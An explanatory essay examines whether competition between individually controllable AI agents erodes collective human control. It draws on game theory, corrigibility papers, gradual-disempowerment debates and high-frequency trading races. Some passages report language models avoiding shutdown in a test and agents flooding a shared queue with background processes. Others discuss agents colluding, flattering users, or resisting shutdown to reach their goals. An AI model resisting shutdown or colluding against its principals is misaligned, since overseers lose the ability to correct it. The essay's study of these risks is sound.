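# Whether Competition Between Individually Overseen AI Agents Erodes Human Control in Aggregate

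## Background: agents, principals and electronic markets

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person or firm without step-by-step instruction, such as booking freight, buying shares, setting prices or writing software. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that most work on the safety of such programs looks at one system at a time. When many agents compete on behalf of different owners, they may together produce a result that no owner chose and none can prevent alone, even if each owner can correct or stop its own agent at any moment. This possibility is not new in finance, where trading programs competed on exchanges long before language models could act for anyone.

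### Two obedient agents and a poor result

Suppose that two haulage firms, North and South, book loading slots at the same port through the port's website. Each firm has an agent with the same plain instruction: get as many slots as possible. The site slows down as requests pile up, so an agent that asks constantly crowds out one that asks once a minute, and two agents that ask constantly clog the site for both. With invented numbers, the slots per day might come out like this:

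| | South asks once a minute | South asks constantly |
|---|---|---|
| **North asks once a minute** | 10 each | North 2, South 16 |
| **North asks constantly** | North 16, South 2 | 5 each |

North gets more slots if its agent asks constantly, whatever South does. It gets 16 instead of 10 if South's agent holds back, and 5 instead of 2 if South's agent also asks constantly. The same is true for South, so both agents ask constantly and each firm gets 5 slots, half of what it would have had if both had held back. This pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no participant can gain by changing only its own choice.

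Each agent did what its firm told it to do and would slow down or stop on command. But if North slows its agent down, North drops from 5 slots to 2, and if it switches the agent off, it gets none. The port operator can limit every firm to one request a minute, and both firms then get their 10 slots. The two firms could also agree on that limit, provided each could trust the other to keep to it.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which something close to this happened. The company asked AI agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other means to coordinate, and they soon set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic attributes this partly to the agents' similarity, since copies of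 similar models tend to make the same bad move at the same time. A more varied population might crowd the queue less, but the incentive in the table does not depend on the agents being similar.

### Principals, agents and corrigibility

The terms *principal* and *agent* come from economics. A principal is the person or firm an agent acts for. Here, an agent is any program that acts for a principal, from a simple trading algorithm to a language-model system. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) uses the term *delegation game* for a situation in which several principals each send their own agent.

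Economists have mostly studied what can go wrong between one principal and one agent. An employer cannot see how hard an employee works, and the buyer of a used car cannot see its faults, so the better-informed side can exploit the other. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) apply this theory to AI systems in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. They call the gap between the outcome a principal intended and what the system did *agency loss*, and the remedies they take from economics include closer monitoring, better screening and rewards that depend on results. Those remedies would not help North and South, because each firm can already see everything its agent does and the agent has no aim of its own to hide.

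*Corrigible* is a newer word in this sense, and goes back to *Corrigibility*, a workshop paper by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015). The paper sets four requirements for a corrigible agent. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a corrigible agent more briefly as one that follows a human overseer's instructions without improperly influencing that person.

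Soares and colleagues thought all this hard to achieve because a capable agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, since it will reach the goal more fully if it keeps running. They show the difficulty in a model with three steps: the agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent earns points for its normal goal if they leave the button alone, and a fixed reward for shutting down if they press it. If the reward is too small, the agent gains by keeping the programmers away from the button, and if it is too large, the agent gains by provoking them to press it. In this small case, a reward equal to the best score available without shutdown removes both incentives, but the paper leaves the general problem open.

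All four requirements concern a single agent and the people in charge of it. None covers other agents with different owners, so North's agent could meet all four and still help clog the port's website.

Corrigibility also differs from alignment, which roughly means that an agent pursues what its principal wants. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, repeats a standard distinction between alignment with a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, which can conflict. A simple trading program that halts on command is corrigible even though it has no grasp of its owner's interests. An assistant that refuses to be interrupted in the middle of a sale because it knows those interests well is aligned in one sense but not corrigible. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves a related result for a one-round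 game in which an assistant can act, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. Some policies meet the shutdown requirements but leave the human with an expected loss, while others bring an expected gain but break the requirements. Benefit to the human is not quite the same as alignment, but the lesson for a principal is similar, since an agent that stops when told may have been doing harm until then.

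Corrigibility is a property of the agent, whereas *per-agent control* is the principal's power to instruct, limit and stop their own agent. Even with a willing agent, the principal has to notice the problem, stop the agent in time and be able to live with what it has already done. A perfectly obedient program can lose its owner a great deal of money before the owner notices. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal study, points out that people can hardly monitor systems that operate at superhuman speed and scale, and that kill switches (controls that stop a program or a firm's whole order flow at once) and rollbacks may fail where an agent's acts are irreversible.

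*Collective control* is the power of the principals acting together, or of a public authority, to choose or change the joint result. North and South had full per-agent control but no collective control until the port operator stepped in. A limit like the operator's, which binds all participants at once, is a *market-level intervention*.

### Three ways to lose control in aggregate

Losing control to many competing agents can mean at least three things, and an event may involve only one of them.

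They may mean that nobody wanted the result. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes a simple case in which language-model agents share a reserve. Each withdrawal meets one agent's current demand, but similar withdrawals by several agents deplete the reserve and reduce later service for the whole group. An overfished lake has the same structure. A price war does not, because customers welcome it even though the sellers regret it.

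They may instead mean that no single principal could have prevented the result, which is a separate question from whether anyone wanted it. A faulty program at one large firm can cause a fall in a share price that benefits nobody, even though the firm could have ended the episode by switching the program off. In the price war, many people are pleased with the result, but no seller can stop it by withdrawing.

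Or they may mean that oversight itself becomes a competitive disadvantage. A firm that has a person approve every booking might need thirty seconds for each one. At the request rate in Anthropic's experiment, a rival's unsupervised agent would make 900 requests in that time. *Regulating AI Agents* notes more generally that effective oversight is costly and can undermine the main attraction of an autonomous agent, which is that it works alone. Hammond and colleagues expect systems that act autonomously and adapt to have a competitive advantage over those with humans in the loop, and Anthropic expects some institutions to become agent-only because agents win there on speed or cost. These forecasts are based on incentives, and none of the three sources measures how much business a firm would lose by keeping oversight. If the forecasts hold, principals will give up control one after another,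 each for a sound commercial reason.

Three questions help to tell these situations apart. Did each principal keep the power to stop its own agent? If one did not, per-agent control failed, and a better stop switch may be enough to fix the problem. Did anyone want the result? If so, the case may be a conflict of interest that one side won, even if the losing side sees it as a loss of control. Was the result changed by a control on one agent or by a rule for the whole market? This last question is the most practical, because it bears on where regulators and firms should spend their effort.

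### How an electronic exchange works

More than half of the world's financial markets use a limit order book, according to Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010) in their survey *Limit order books*. The book is an exchange's list of standing offers to buy and sell. A trader adds to it by sending a limit order, which is a commitment to buy up to a certain number of shares at no more than a stated price, or to sell them at no less. If the exchange can match the order with an earlier one, the trade happens at once. If it cannot, the order joins the list and stays there until somebody trades against it or it is withdrawn. Here is an invented book for one share, with five orders in it:

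| Side | Price | Shares | Firm | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.05 | 300 | D | 10:00:01 |
| Sell | $10.03 | 200 | C | 10:00:06 |
| Sell | $10.03 | 100 | M | 10:00:02 |
| Buy | $10.00 | 100 | M | 10:00:02 |
| Buy | $9.99 | 400 | E | 10:00:04 |

The bid is the highest price anyone offers to pay, here $10.00. The ask is the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell, here $10.03. The spread is the difference between them, here three cents.

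Now an investor sends an order to buy 250 shares at up to $10.04. Most exchanges decide who sells by the rule that *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) describes as price-time priority: the best price goes first, and among orders at the same price, the earliest goes first. M and C both ask $10.03, but M's order arrived four seconds earlier. M therefore sells all of its 100 shares, C sells 150 and keeps 50 on the list, and D sells nothing. The investor pays $10.03 per share, or $2,507.50 in total, because a trade takes place at the price of the order already on the list.

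A larger order would have moved the prices. If the investor had wanted 400 shares, M and C would have supplied 300, and the other 100 would have joined the list as an offer to buy at $10.04, making the bid $10.04 and the ask $10.05. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) describes a similar case with Microsoft shares. A buyer asks for 2,000 shares at up to $24.08 and gets 1,700 from the standing sellers. The other 300 become the highest offer to buy, which raises the bid from $24.062 to $24.08.

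Firm M has an order on each side of the book, which makes it a market maker, a trader who keeps offers to buy and to sell open and earns the gap between their prices. M has just sold 100 shares at $10.03 each. If somebody now sells it 100 shares at $10.00, M has made three dollars and holds as many shares as it did before the two trades. In return, other traders can buy or sell at once instead of waiting for a partner. M's risk is that news arrives while its offers are open. If the share is suddenly worth $10.10, M loses seven cents a share to whoever accepts its $10.03 offer before it can cancel, and a few millionths of a second can decide who gets there first. Programs now do most market making. According to Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, high-frequency trading firms, whose programs handle orders in fractions of a second, had taken over market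 making on most venues by the late 2000s.

Nobody in this arrangement sets the spread. If M had cancelled its offer to sell before the investor arrived, the ask would have stayed at $10.03, because C was also offering to sell at that price. M had complete control of its own order but no power to raise the best ask. *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) treats spreads, depth and stability as properties of the whole market that depend on the exchange's rules and on how all the traders respond to them. No participant leads or coordinates the others, and the traders need not know who the others are.

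### Why trading programs make a good test

Großmann argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a group of well-behaved systems can behave badly, and he cites several experiments with language models in support. He concedes that none of these experiments establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted, so a critic can always attribute the group's harm to a hidden flaw in its members.

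It is also uncertain whether language models will accept being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews a test in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the next request would shut them down. Three of the models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. Thorstad is not much alarmed, because clearer instructions reduced the behaviour. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, though only to 72% for Grok 4, and Google DeepMind researchers later found that clearer instructions eliminated it in the three models they tested. Even on that reading, whether a language model will stop when told depends on how the request is worded.

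There is little reason to doubt that an ordinary trading program can be shut down. Soares and colleagues say that it is easy to build simple agents that shut down when a button is pressed, and that the problem begins only when an agent can consider disabling the button or persuading its programmers not to press it. A program that posts and cancels share orders considers neither, so resistance to shutdown cannot be the reason if a market full of such programs goes wrong.

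Trading has two more advantages as a test. First, an authority can identify the programs' owners. Traders may be anonymous to one another, but an exchange knows which member firm sent an order, so one can ask what that firm wanted and whether it could have stopped. Second, the programs leave records. Gould and colleagues call historical order-book data unusually rich and detailed, and Aldridge describes research on the London Stock Exchange that could use even the failed orders, which ordinary trade data leave out.

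These programs may be too simple for us to learn much from them about AI agents, which can bargain, persuade and change their plans. Trading is evidence that obedience was not enough to prevent harm, but not of how agents that do resist would behave in the same market. There is some evidence, though, that a market's rules matter more than its traders' intelligence. Aldridge recalls a 1993 experiment in which Gode and Sunder let programs bid at random, subject only to a budget limit that ruled out loss-making trades. The market allocated goods almost as efficiently as one with human traders, but it did not do so without the limit.

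However, efficiency on an ordinary day is a modest standard. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) found that trading programs had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but some studies suggested certain types make periods of stress worse, as high-frequency traders did in the crash of 6 May 2010.

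## The theoretical argument that obedient agents are not enough, and its critics

The haulage firms North and South each kept full control of an obedient agent and still lost half their loading slots. The numbers in that example were invented, so it cannot show how bad such a result can get or exactly what the firms lacked. Sourbut and colleagues answer both questions mathematically. Other writers disagree about whether a whole economy of capable and loyal agents could go wrong in the same way.

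### Delegation games

A delegation game consists of two games over the same choices. Payoffs in the *agent game* measure each outcome's value to each agent, and payoffs in the *principal game* measure its value to each principal. Every principal has one agent, and only the agents act. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose a route for a passenger, either the motorway or a road along the beach. A car gets 6 points for the motorway and 2 for the beach road, but if both cars pick the same road, each loses 3 points on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. The passengers have their own scores, and passenger 1 likes the beach.

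| Car 1 takes | Car 2 takes | Points for cars 1 and 2 | Points for passengers 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| A | B | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| B | A | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| B | B | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

The paper measures four things. *Individual alignment* is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. Points on two different scales do not compare, so the calculation first shifts each player's payoffs by a constant and divides them by their overall size, which leaves the preferences unchanged. If û stands for the principal's rescaled payoffs, u for the agent's, and m for the size of the gap between them, then

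individual alignment = 1 − ½ · m(û − u).

The result is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. For car 1, subtracting 3 from its points and dividing by the largest remainder gives 0, 1, −⅓ and −1 for the four rows of the table. The same steps give −1, 0, 1 and 0 for its passenger. The largest gap is 4/3, in the row where car 1 has the beach road to itself, so car 1's alignment is 1 − ⅔, or ⅓. Car 2's alignment is higher, at 5/6.

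*Individual capability* is how well an agent does by its own lights, given what the others do:

individual capability = (payoff achieved − worst available) ÷ (best available − worst available).

An agent that could get anything from 20 to 100 points and gets 80 has a capability of 0.75.

The other two measures concern the agents as a group. *Collective alignment* measures how closely each agent's preferences match the group's average payoff, giving more weight to agents with more at stake. It reaches 1 only if all the agents want the same thing, and for the two cars it is ⅓. *Collective capability* is the share of the avoidable loss that the agents prevent by working together. It is 0 if both cars always take the motorway and so average 3 points, and 1 if they average 4, the most the table allows. The definition does not specify how they cooperate, whether through promises, communication,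 norms or institutions.

An agent with perfect individual alignment and capability is more than corrigible, because it pursues exactly what its principal wants and makes no mistakes in doing so. If bad results still occur when all agents are like this, a better stop switch would not prevent them.

### How bad the result can be under perfect control

The central result, Lemma 2, is that for any x above zero, however small, there is a two-player, two-action game in which both agents score 1 for individual alignment and 1 for individual capability, yet the only Nash equilibrium gives the principals a loss of 1 − x. The loss is the gap between the best average payoff the principals could have had and the one they get, as a share of the range between everyone's own worst outcome and everyone's own best.

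The proof uses a prisoner's dilemma, the standard name for a game like the one over loading slots, where selfish choices leave both players worse off:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 1 − x/2 each | 0 for 1, 1 for 2 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 1 for 1, 0 for 2 | x/2 each |

Because control is perfect, these payoffs apply to both the agents and their principals. Each player does better with B whatever the other plays, so both play B and get x/2. They could each have had 1 − x/2, which is 1 − x more. If x is 0.02, each principal gets 0.01 instead of a possible 0.99.

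Lemma 4 also shows that principals who want nearly the same thing can still suffer a large loss. Its proof uses the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price, both receive roughly the lower of the two, and whoever named it gets a small bonus at the other's expense. Each player does best by going one step below the other, so the only equilibrium is the bottom price. With k prices to choose from, the two players' payoffs never differ by more than 3/(k + 1) of the range. As k grows, their interests become almost identical, but the loss approaches the whole range.

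Both lemmas concern what is possible and don't establish how often real firms face such games. The paper also simulates randomly generated games with about ten outcomes, in which the principals' average welfare rose with each of the four measures and depended more on alignment than on capability. But random payoffs are a poor guide to how common prisoner's dilemmas are in business.

Theorem 1 puts a ceiling on the principals' loss in any delegation game:

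loss ≤ (4K/n) · Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r\*[(w₀ − wε) + (1 − CC)(w\* − w₀)] + R.

The first term covers misaligned agents. IAᵢ is the individual alignment of agent i, m̂ᵢ is the strength of its principal's preferences, n is the number of principals, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures distance. In the square brackets, w\* is the agents' best possible average payoff, w₀ is their payoff in the worst equilibrium if they make no mistakes, and wε is their payoff in the worst equilibrium with the mistakes they actually make. CC is collective capability, r\* converts the agents' points into the principals', and R is a remainder for cases where that conversion differs between pairs.

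Under perfect control, the first term and the loss from mistakes (w₀ − wε) are both zero. Apart from the remainder, this leaves (1 − CC)(w\* − w₀), the part of the avoidable loss that the agents together fail to avoid. A principal cannot reduce this part further by making its own agent more obedient or more skilled.

### Two cars on one motorway

Suppose that in the example each passenger scores the routes exactly as their car does. Each car then does better on the motorway whatever the other does, getting 3 points instead of 2, or 6 instead of 0. Both take it, so the cars and their passengers average 3 points when they could have averaged 4. The ceiling in Theorem 1 is 1 − CC here. If the cars do not cooperate at all, that ceiling is 1, which equals the point they lose.

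However, not every principal would gain from the better outcome. If car 1 moves to the beach road, passenger 2 goes from 3 points to 6, but passenger 1 drops from 3 to 2 and so has reason to refuse. They could take turns, which gives each 4 points on average, or passenger 2 could compensate passenger 1. Either way, they have to agree on who gives way first or how much passenger 2 pays.

With the passengers' original scores, the same traffic jam is caused by poor control of one agent. Both cars take the motorway, and the passengers get 2 and 3 points. If car 1 took the beach road instead, they would get 4 and 6. Better control of car 1 would fix this without any agreement between the passengers, because passenger 1 only has to tell the car to take the beach road. An observer who saw only the two cars in the jam could not tell which case it was.

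### Keeping or dropping a human check

The principals' own decision to give up oversight can be a prisoner's dilemma, in which case both would be better off if both kept it. Suppose that North and South each have a person approve every booking their agent makes, and that together they earn $20,000 a day. Firms that work at the same speed split this equally. If only one firm drops the check, its agent gets to most of the bookings first and earns $16,000, which leaves $4,000 for the other firm. An unchecked agent's errors cost its own firm $3,000 a day. These numbers are again invented.

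| | South keeps the check | South drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **North keeps the check** | 10 each | North 4, South 13 |
| **North drops it** | North 13, South 4 | 7 each |

North earns more without the check whatever South does, and the same is true for South, so both drop it and earn 7 instead of 10. Neither ends up faster than the other, and both now pay for the errors. Each firm still has the power to oversee its agent and can bring the check back at any time, but because of competition, a firm that does so alone sees its earnings fall from 7 to 4. Stock-trading firms have run a real race of this general kind, over fractions of a second.

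In this example, a firm gains 6 by pulling ahead of its rival or catching up with it. If unchecked errors cost each firm more than 6, both would keep the check without any agreement, so the argument applies to errors that are tolerable to a firm rather than ruinous. But a firm counts only the errors it pays for, so if most of the damage falls on customers or bystanders, it may profit from dropping a check that is well worth keeping for everyone together.

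### When agents decide whether to ask

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies agents that choose whether to ask a human, whereas in this dilemma the firms choose whether to have a check. The paper builds on the off-switch game, a model of a single robot that is unsure what its human wants. The robot has a reason to let the human decide, as long as the human usually decides well.

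In the version with two agents, each can take one of two actions or ask the human to pick between them. The human picks well with some probability, which the paper calls the human's rationality, and badly otherwise. The agents are unsure which of two games they are playing. The paper calls the set-up corrigible if the only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to ask. This differs from how Soares and colleagues use the word, since an agent that never asks might still stop when told.

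The simplest case resembles two industrial robots with two materials to process. In one version of the game, the first robot should take the first material and the second robot should take the second. In the other version, they should swap. In both versions, each robot's best action does not depend on what its partner does. A more rational human gives the robots more reason to ask the human, and over a range of beliefs both robots do.

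The second case adds a possible conflict. In one of its two games, as in rock-paper-scissors, each agent's best move depends on the other's, and no pair of fixed moves is stable. For some combinations of beliefs, an agent now asks for supervision more as the human becomes less rational. Dable-Heath and colleagues call this region counterintuitive and hard to predict. In the same case, they also find a region where both agents always ask, which a designer could aim for.

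An agent's willingness to seek supervision can therefore depend on the other players as well as on its own design. The model is an imperfect picture of competing firms because both agents answer to the same human and asking has no downside. In the contest between North and South, the problem came entirely from the delay that asking caused, and adding that delay to the model would presumably make agents ask less often.

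The paper also considers an agent that defends a computer network against an attacker. If the human is perfectly reliable and shares the agent's goal, even slight uncertainty about the relevant payoffs makes the agent ask the human. If the human picks at random, the agent is at best indifferent to asking, and if the human always picks the worse action, the agent never asks. The authors expect agents to ask less as the number of possible actions and opponents grows, because the human's answer then gives them less information.

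### Critch's production web

These models are small, but Critch (2021) applies similar reasoning to the whole economy in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. *Multipolar* means that there are many powerful parties rather than one. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The group arrives even if the people at the front change places with those behind, and anyone who wanders off soon catches up. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade that friend alone.

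In his main story, the "production web", companies adopt software that automates management, and those that hold back fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another and replace nearly all their staff. They sell goods so cheaply that nobody can make a legal case that they do harm, and their boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely placate them. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need but machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

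Critch then changes the details. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to do the same or fall behind. The ending stays the same because in each version the pressure to produce faster keeps removing whatever is slow. He concludes that aligning or shutting down particular systems or companies would not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure. But because he chose the endings himself, the variations show what he means by a robust process without providing evidence that the economy contains one.

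The most direct objection is that these companies do not behave like companies with loyal agents. An automated manager that was loyal to its shareholders could compete as hard as any other and still give them the profits. It would warn them if the company was about to destroy their drinking water, and would work as hard to secure water as electricity. Competition might force it to be efficient without making it stop caring who benefits. This objection succeeds against the story as Critch tells it, because he describes the companies' true objectives as opaque networks of parameters, tuned to yield productive business practices, and says that people finally discover these objectives are misaligned with human survival. That is a failure of individual alignment, even if competition helped to cause it.

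The scenario does not require disloyal agents if the boards themselves give up their checks, as North and South did. Each board tells its automated manager to stop asking for approval because the delay loses business. The manager warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, the board accepts this, and the manager obeys. Critics may answer that a manager whose decisions drift ever further from what its board wants is simply misaligned, but that answer risks making the question impossible to test. Großmann points out that if any harmful outcome counts as proof of misalignment, the term explains every failure without predicting any. He proposes judging a system against a target fixed in advance, much as negligence law judges people by what they could have known when they acted. By that standard, a manager that follows an informed instruction to hurry is aligned with that instruction,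 which the board gives because of what its rivals do.

Loyalty to shareholders is also narrower than loyalty to everyone affected. Suppose a thousand companies draw on one river. A manager that spares the river imposes the full cost on its own shareholders, who receive only a small part of the benefit. Even if it explains this to them truthfully and they all regret the situation, they would still be worse off if only their company spared the river. The objection is therefore stronger against the idea that companies would cheat their own shareholders than against the idea that they would damage something they all share.

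### Hanson and the economics of agency

Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, uses the economic theory of principals and agents to object to a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In that scenario, capable systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profit, until people lose any real influence over society. Hanson argues that economists have studied agency problems at length and have not found that smarter agents are worse for their principals, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses in those models are generally modest. He suggests that a twelve-year-old monarch who needs someone to run the kingdom is probably better off with capable candidates than with dull ones.

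This is a serious argument against the view that intelligence alone makes an agent dangerous to its owner. It does not affect Lemma 2, in which the agents hide nothing and want nothing for themselves. The loss in that lemma arises between the two principal-agent pairs, so solving every problem between a single principal and its agent would not remove it.

### What experiments can settle

The dispute over loyalty would be easier to resolve if someone had tested agents of proven loyalty in competition, but none of the experiments that Großmann reviews did this. The experiments also define alignment differently. In one, an agent counts as aligned if it sticks to its own default opinion, while in another, alignment is a score for the ethics of the solutions that agents produce.

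In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) think that individually aligned agents can take part in harmful collective behaviour, but argue that neither lists of risks nor observation of agent populations can identify its cause. The observed behaviour may reflect the platform, the similarity of the models, human interference or timing. They propose that researchers write down the exact rules of interaction they suspect, check whether those rules produce the harm, and then vary one rule at a time. A designer can change who sees whose output, who moves first and what the agents remember. Because the same agents take part before and after the change, such a test can isolate a harmful rule even if nobody can certify the agents as perfectly aligned.

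### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, base their argument on institutions' need for people rather than on the goals of AI agents. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because these systems needed human participation to thrive. If machines can replace people at lower cost, that reason to serve people disappears. Decision-makers then face pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist lose their place to others who do not. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would coordinate in time, because the pressures spread from one part of society to another. For instance, a public that tries to protect its economic position through the state has to rely on a state under similar pressure.

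Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks the convincing versions of this story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. He argues that people may stop earning wages, but if AI systems own nothing, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If the systems earn wages, governments can tax them. Machines may produce most of the culture, but people with money still choose what to consume. He also doubts that the few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies would compete until they had all lost power if truthful AI advisers were warning them. He guesses that, if alignment is solved, everyone losing power is one-tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

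Defenders of the thesis can reply that a formal title often outlasts the power that went with it. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the King has little say in how the government spends it. The comparison is imperfect, since English kings lost much of their power in open and often bloody conflicts rather than gradually.

Although Davidson objects to the argument, he accepts that markets and competition could strip most people of influence without anybody deliberately seizing power, and he finds this version much more convincing. It would hardly matter to those people that a small group had kept control. For the question of aggregate human control, though, this would be partly a conflict of interest that the small group won, and that group would have little reason to reverse the outcome.

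Davidson also tries to build the best case for the thesis. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones that adapt the leading companies' systems. The systems do not seek power, but they flatter users and play down distant risks because users prefer that. People who insist on truthful AI use less of it and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. AI is only moderately misaligned, and consumer demand helps keep it so. Davidson considers this scenario possible rather than likely, partly because millions of capable systems would be working to improve alignment.

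### Could loyal agents bargain their way out?

The best reply to the argument is that loyal and capable agents would not leave their principals in a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms in the booking example want to escape it, and their agents could explain the problem, draft an agreement and monitor it faster than lawyers could. Once each agent serves its principal well, cooperation may therefore follow with little extra effort.

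Firms can keep their checks more easily when they compete repeatedly. Suppose North and South agree to keep their checks, and each will drop its own for good if it catches the other cheating. Each firm earns 10 a day while both keep the agreement. A firm that cheats earns 13 a day until the other finds out, and 7 a day from then on. If a firm values each day's profit at d times the profit of the day before, and detection takes k days, keeping the agreement is at least as profitable as cheating when dᵏ is at least ½. For a firm that discounts the future at 10% a year, this holds even if detection takes about seven years. Two patient rivals who expect to compete for a long time should therefore have little difficulty keeping the agreement.

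Davidson expects the leaders of states and AI companies to be in roughly this position, since they are few and will meet repeatedly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks over five years, gives him some indirect support. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competition at 16.6% with no new safeguards, among the highest figures in the survey. Five risks stayed above 10% with practical safeguards, and competition was not one of them. But the question concerned developers and states that race to release unsafe systems, rather than obedient agents in a market.

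Retaliation is a weaker deterrent if the contest may soon be over, because a firm that could drive its rival out of business within a month has little to fear from retaliation the following year. It is also weaker when there are many firms. If one small haulier among five hundred drops its check, the other 499 would hurt themselves by dropping theirs in response, and a newcomer may never have joined the agreement. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* similarly argues that stopping the use of AI in general would require far more coordination than pausing its development, because every nation, firm and individual with something to gain would have to hold back. The small group that Davidson describes could perhaps agree on rules for developers, but the users are a much larger group.

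Even where bargaining works, it does not refute the mathematical result. Sourbut and colleagues note that an agent in a true prisoner's dilemma can do no better than make the selfish choice, and that agents with better means of cooperation would be in a different game. In their terms, the bargaining reply is a claim that collective capability will be close to 1, in which case, by Theorem 1, little of the loss remains. But the reply then relies on something that perfect control of each agent does not supply, such as promises the parties can enforce or a public authority that binds them all.

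Hanson lists easy coordination between agents among the things that tend to make agency problems worse. The skill that would let North's and South's agents agree to keep their human checks would also let them agree on something their principals do not want. Or they might agree to keep the price of freight high, which would serve both principals very well at everyone else's expense.

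## The race for speed in stock trading

North and South's contest over human checks has a real counterpart on stock exchanges, where trading firms compete to act on public news a few millionths of a second before their rivals. Economists call this a latency race, because latency is the delay between a signal and the response to it.

### How one race unfolds

Suppose a share is worth $10.00, and a market maker, M, offers to buy 100 shares at $9.99 and to sell 100 at $10.01. The price of a stock index futures contract in Chicago then jumps. The share normally moves with the index, so every trading firm's program calculates almost at once, from public information, that the share is now worth $10.10. But M's offer to sell at $10.01 is still in the order book, and whoever takes it gains nine cents a share.

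M's program sends a message to cancel the offer. Four rival firms send orders to buy at $10.01, usually with an instruction to fill the order immediately or discard it. The exchange processes messages about a given stock one at a time, in order of arrival. If M's cancellation arrives first, the offer disappears and the rivals get nothing. If a rival's order arrives first, the exchange rejects M's cancellation as too late and the rival pays $1,001 for shares worth $1,010, which traders call sniping.

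Even if all five firms are equally fast, M saves its offer only one time in five, because it has to beat all four rivals.

Futures in Chicago are only one source of such signals. The same US share trades on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, so a price change on one can make offers on all the others out of date.

### Why every firm pays for speed

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, trace these races to the way exchanges work rather than to a temporary lead for whoever has the newest equipment. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate their model. On an average day, investors make 900 trades of 100 shares each with M and pay one cent a share for the service, which is half of M's two-cent spread. Public news moves the share's value by ten cents 100 times a day, and each move sets off a race for $9. All five firms are equally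 fast, so each wins 20 races.

| | From investors | From races | Total for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| **M** | $900 | −$720 | $180 |
| **Each of the four rivals** | $0 | $180 | $180 |

M loses $9 in each of the 80 races that a rival wins, but it still ends the day with as much as each of the others. It therefore has no reason to switch from market making to sniping, and no rival has a reason to take its place. The spread stays at two cents because M would earn more as a sniper if it were narrower, and a rival would undercut M if it were wider. The races only move money from M to its rivals, so the $900 that the five firms share comes entirely from investors.

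Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, use a general form of this condition, which in simplified notation is

I · s/2 = (P + Q) · L.

Here I is the number of investors' trades, s is the spread, and L is the average loss per share when someone trades on an offer that a price jump has made out of date. P is the number of jumps that everyone sees and races to exploit, and Q is the number that one trader knows about before the rest. The example has no private information, so Q is zero and both sides of the equation equal 900 cents. In a real market, Q would be above zero, so there would still be some spread even if nobody raced.

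The prize stays at $900 a day however fast the firms become, because the formula does not include speed. If all five firms cut their reaction time from a thousandth of a second to a millionth, the news still arrives 100 times a day, M's offers still go out of date each time, and someone still reacts first.

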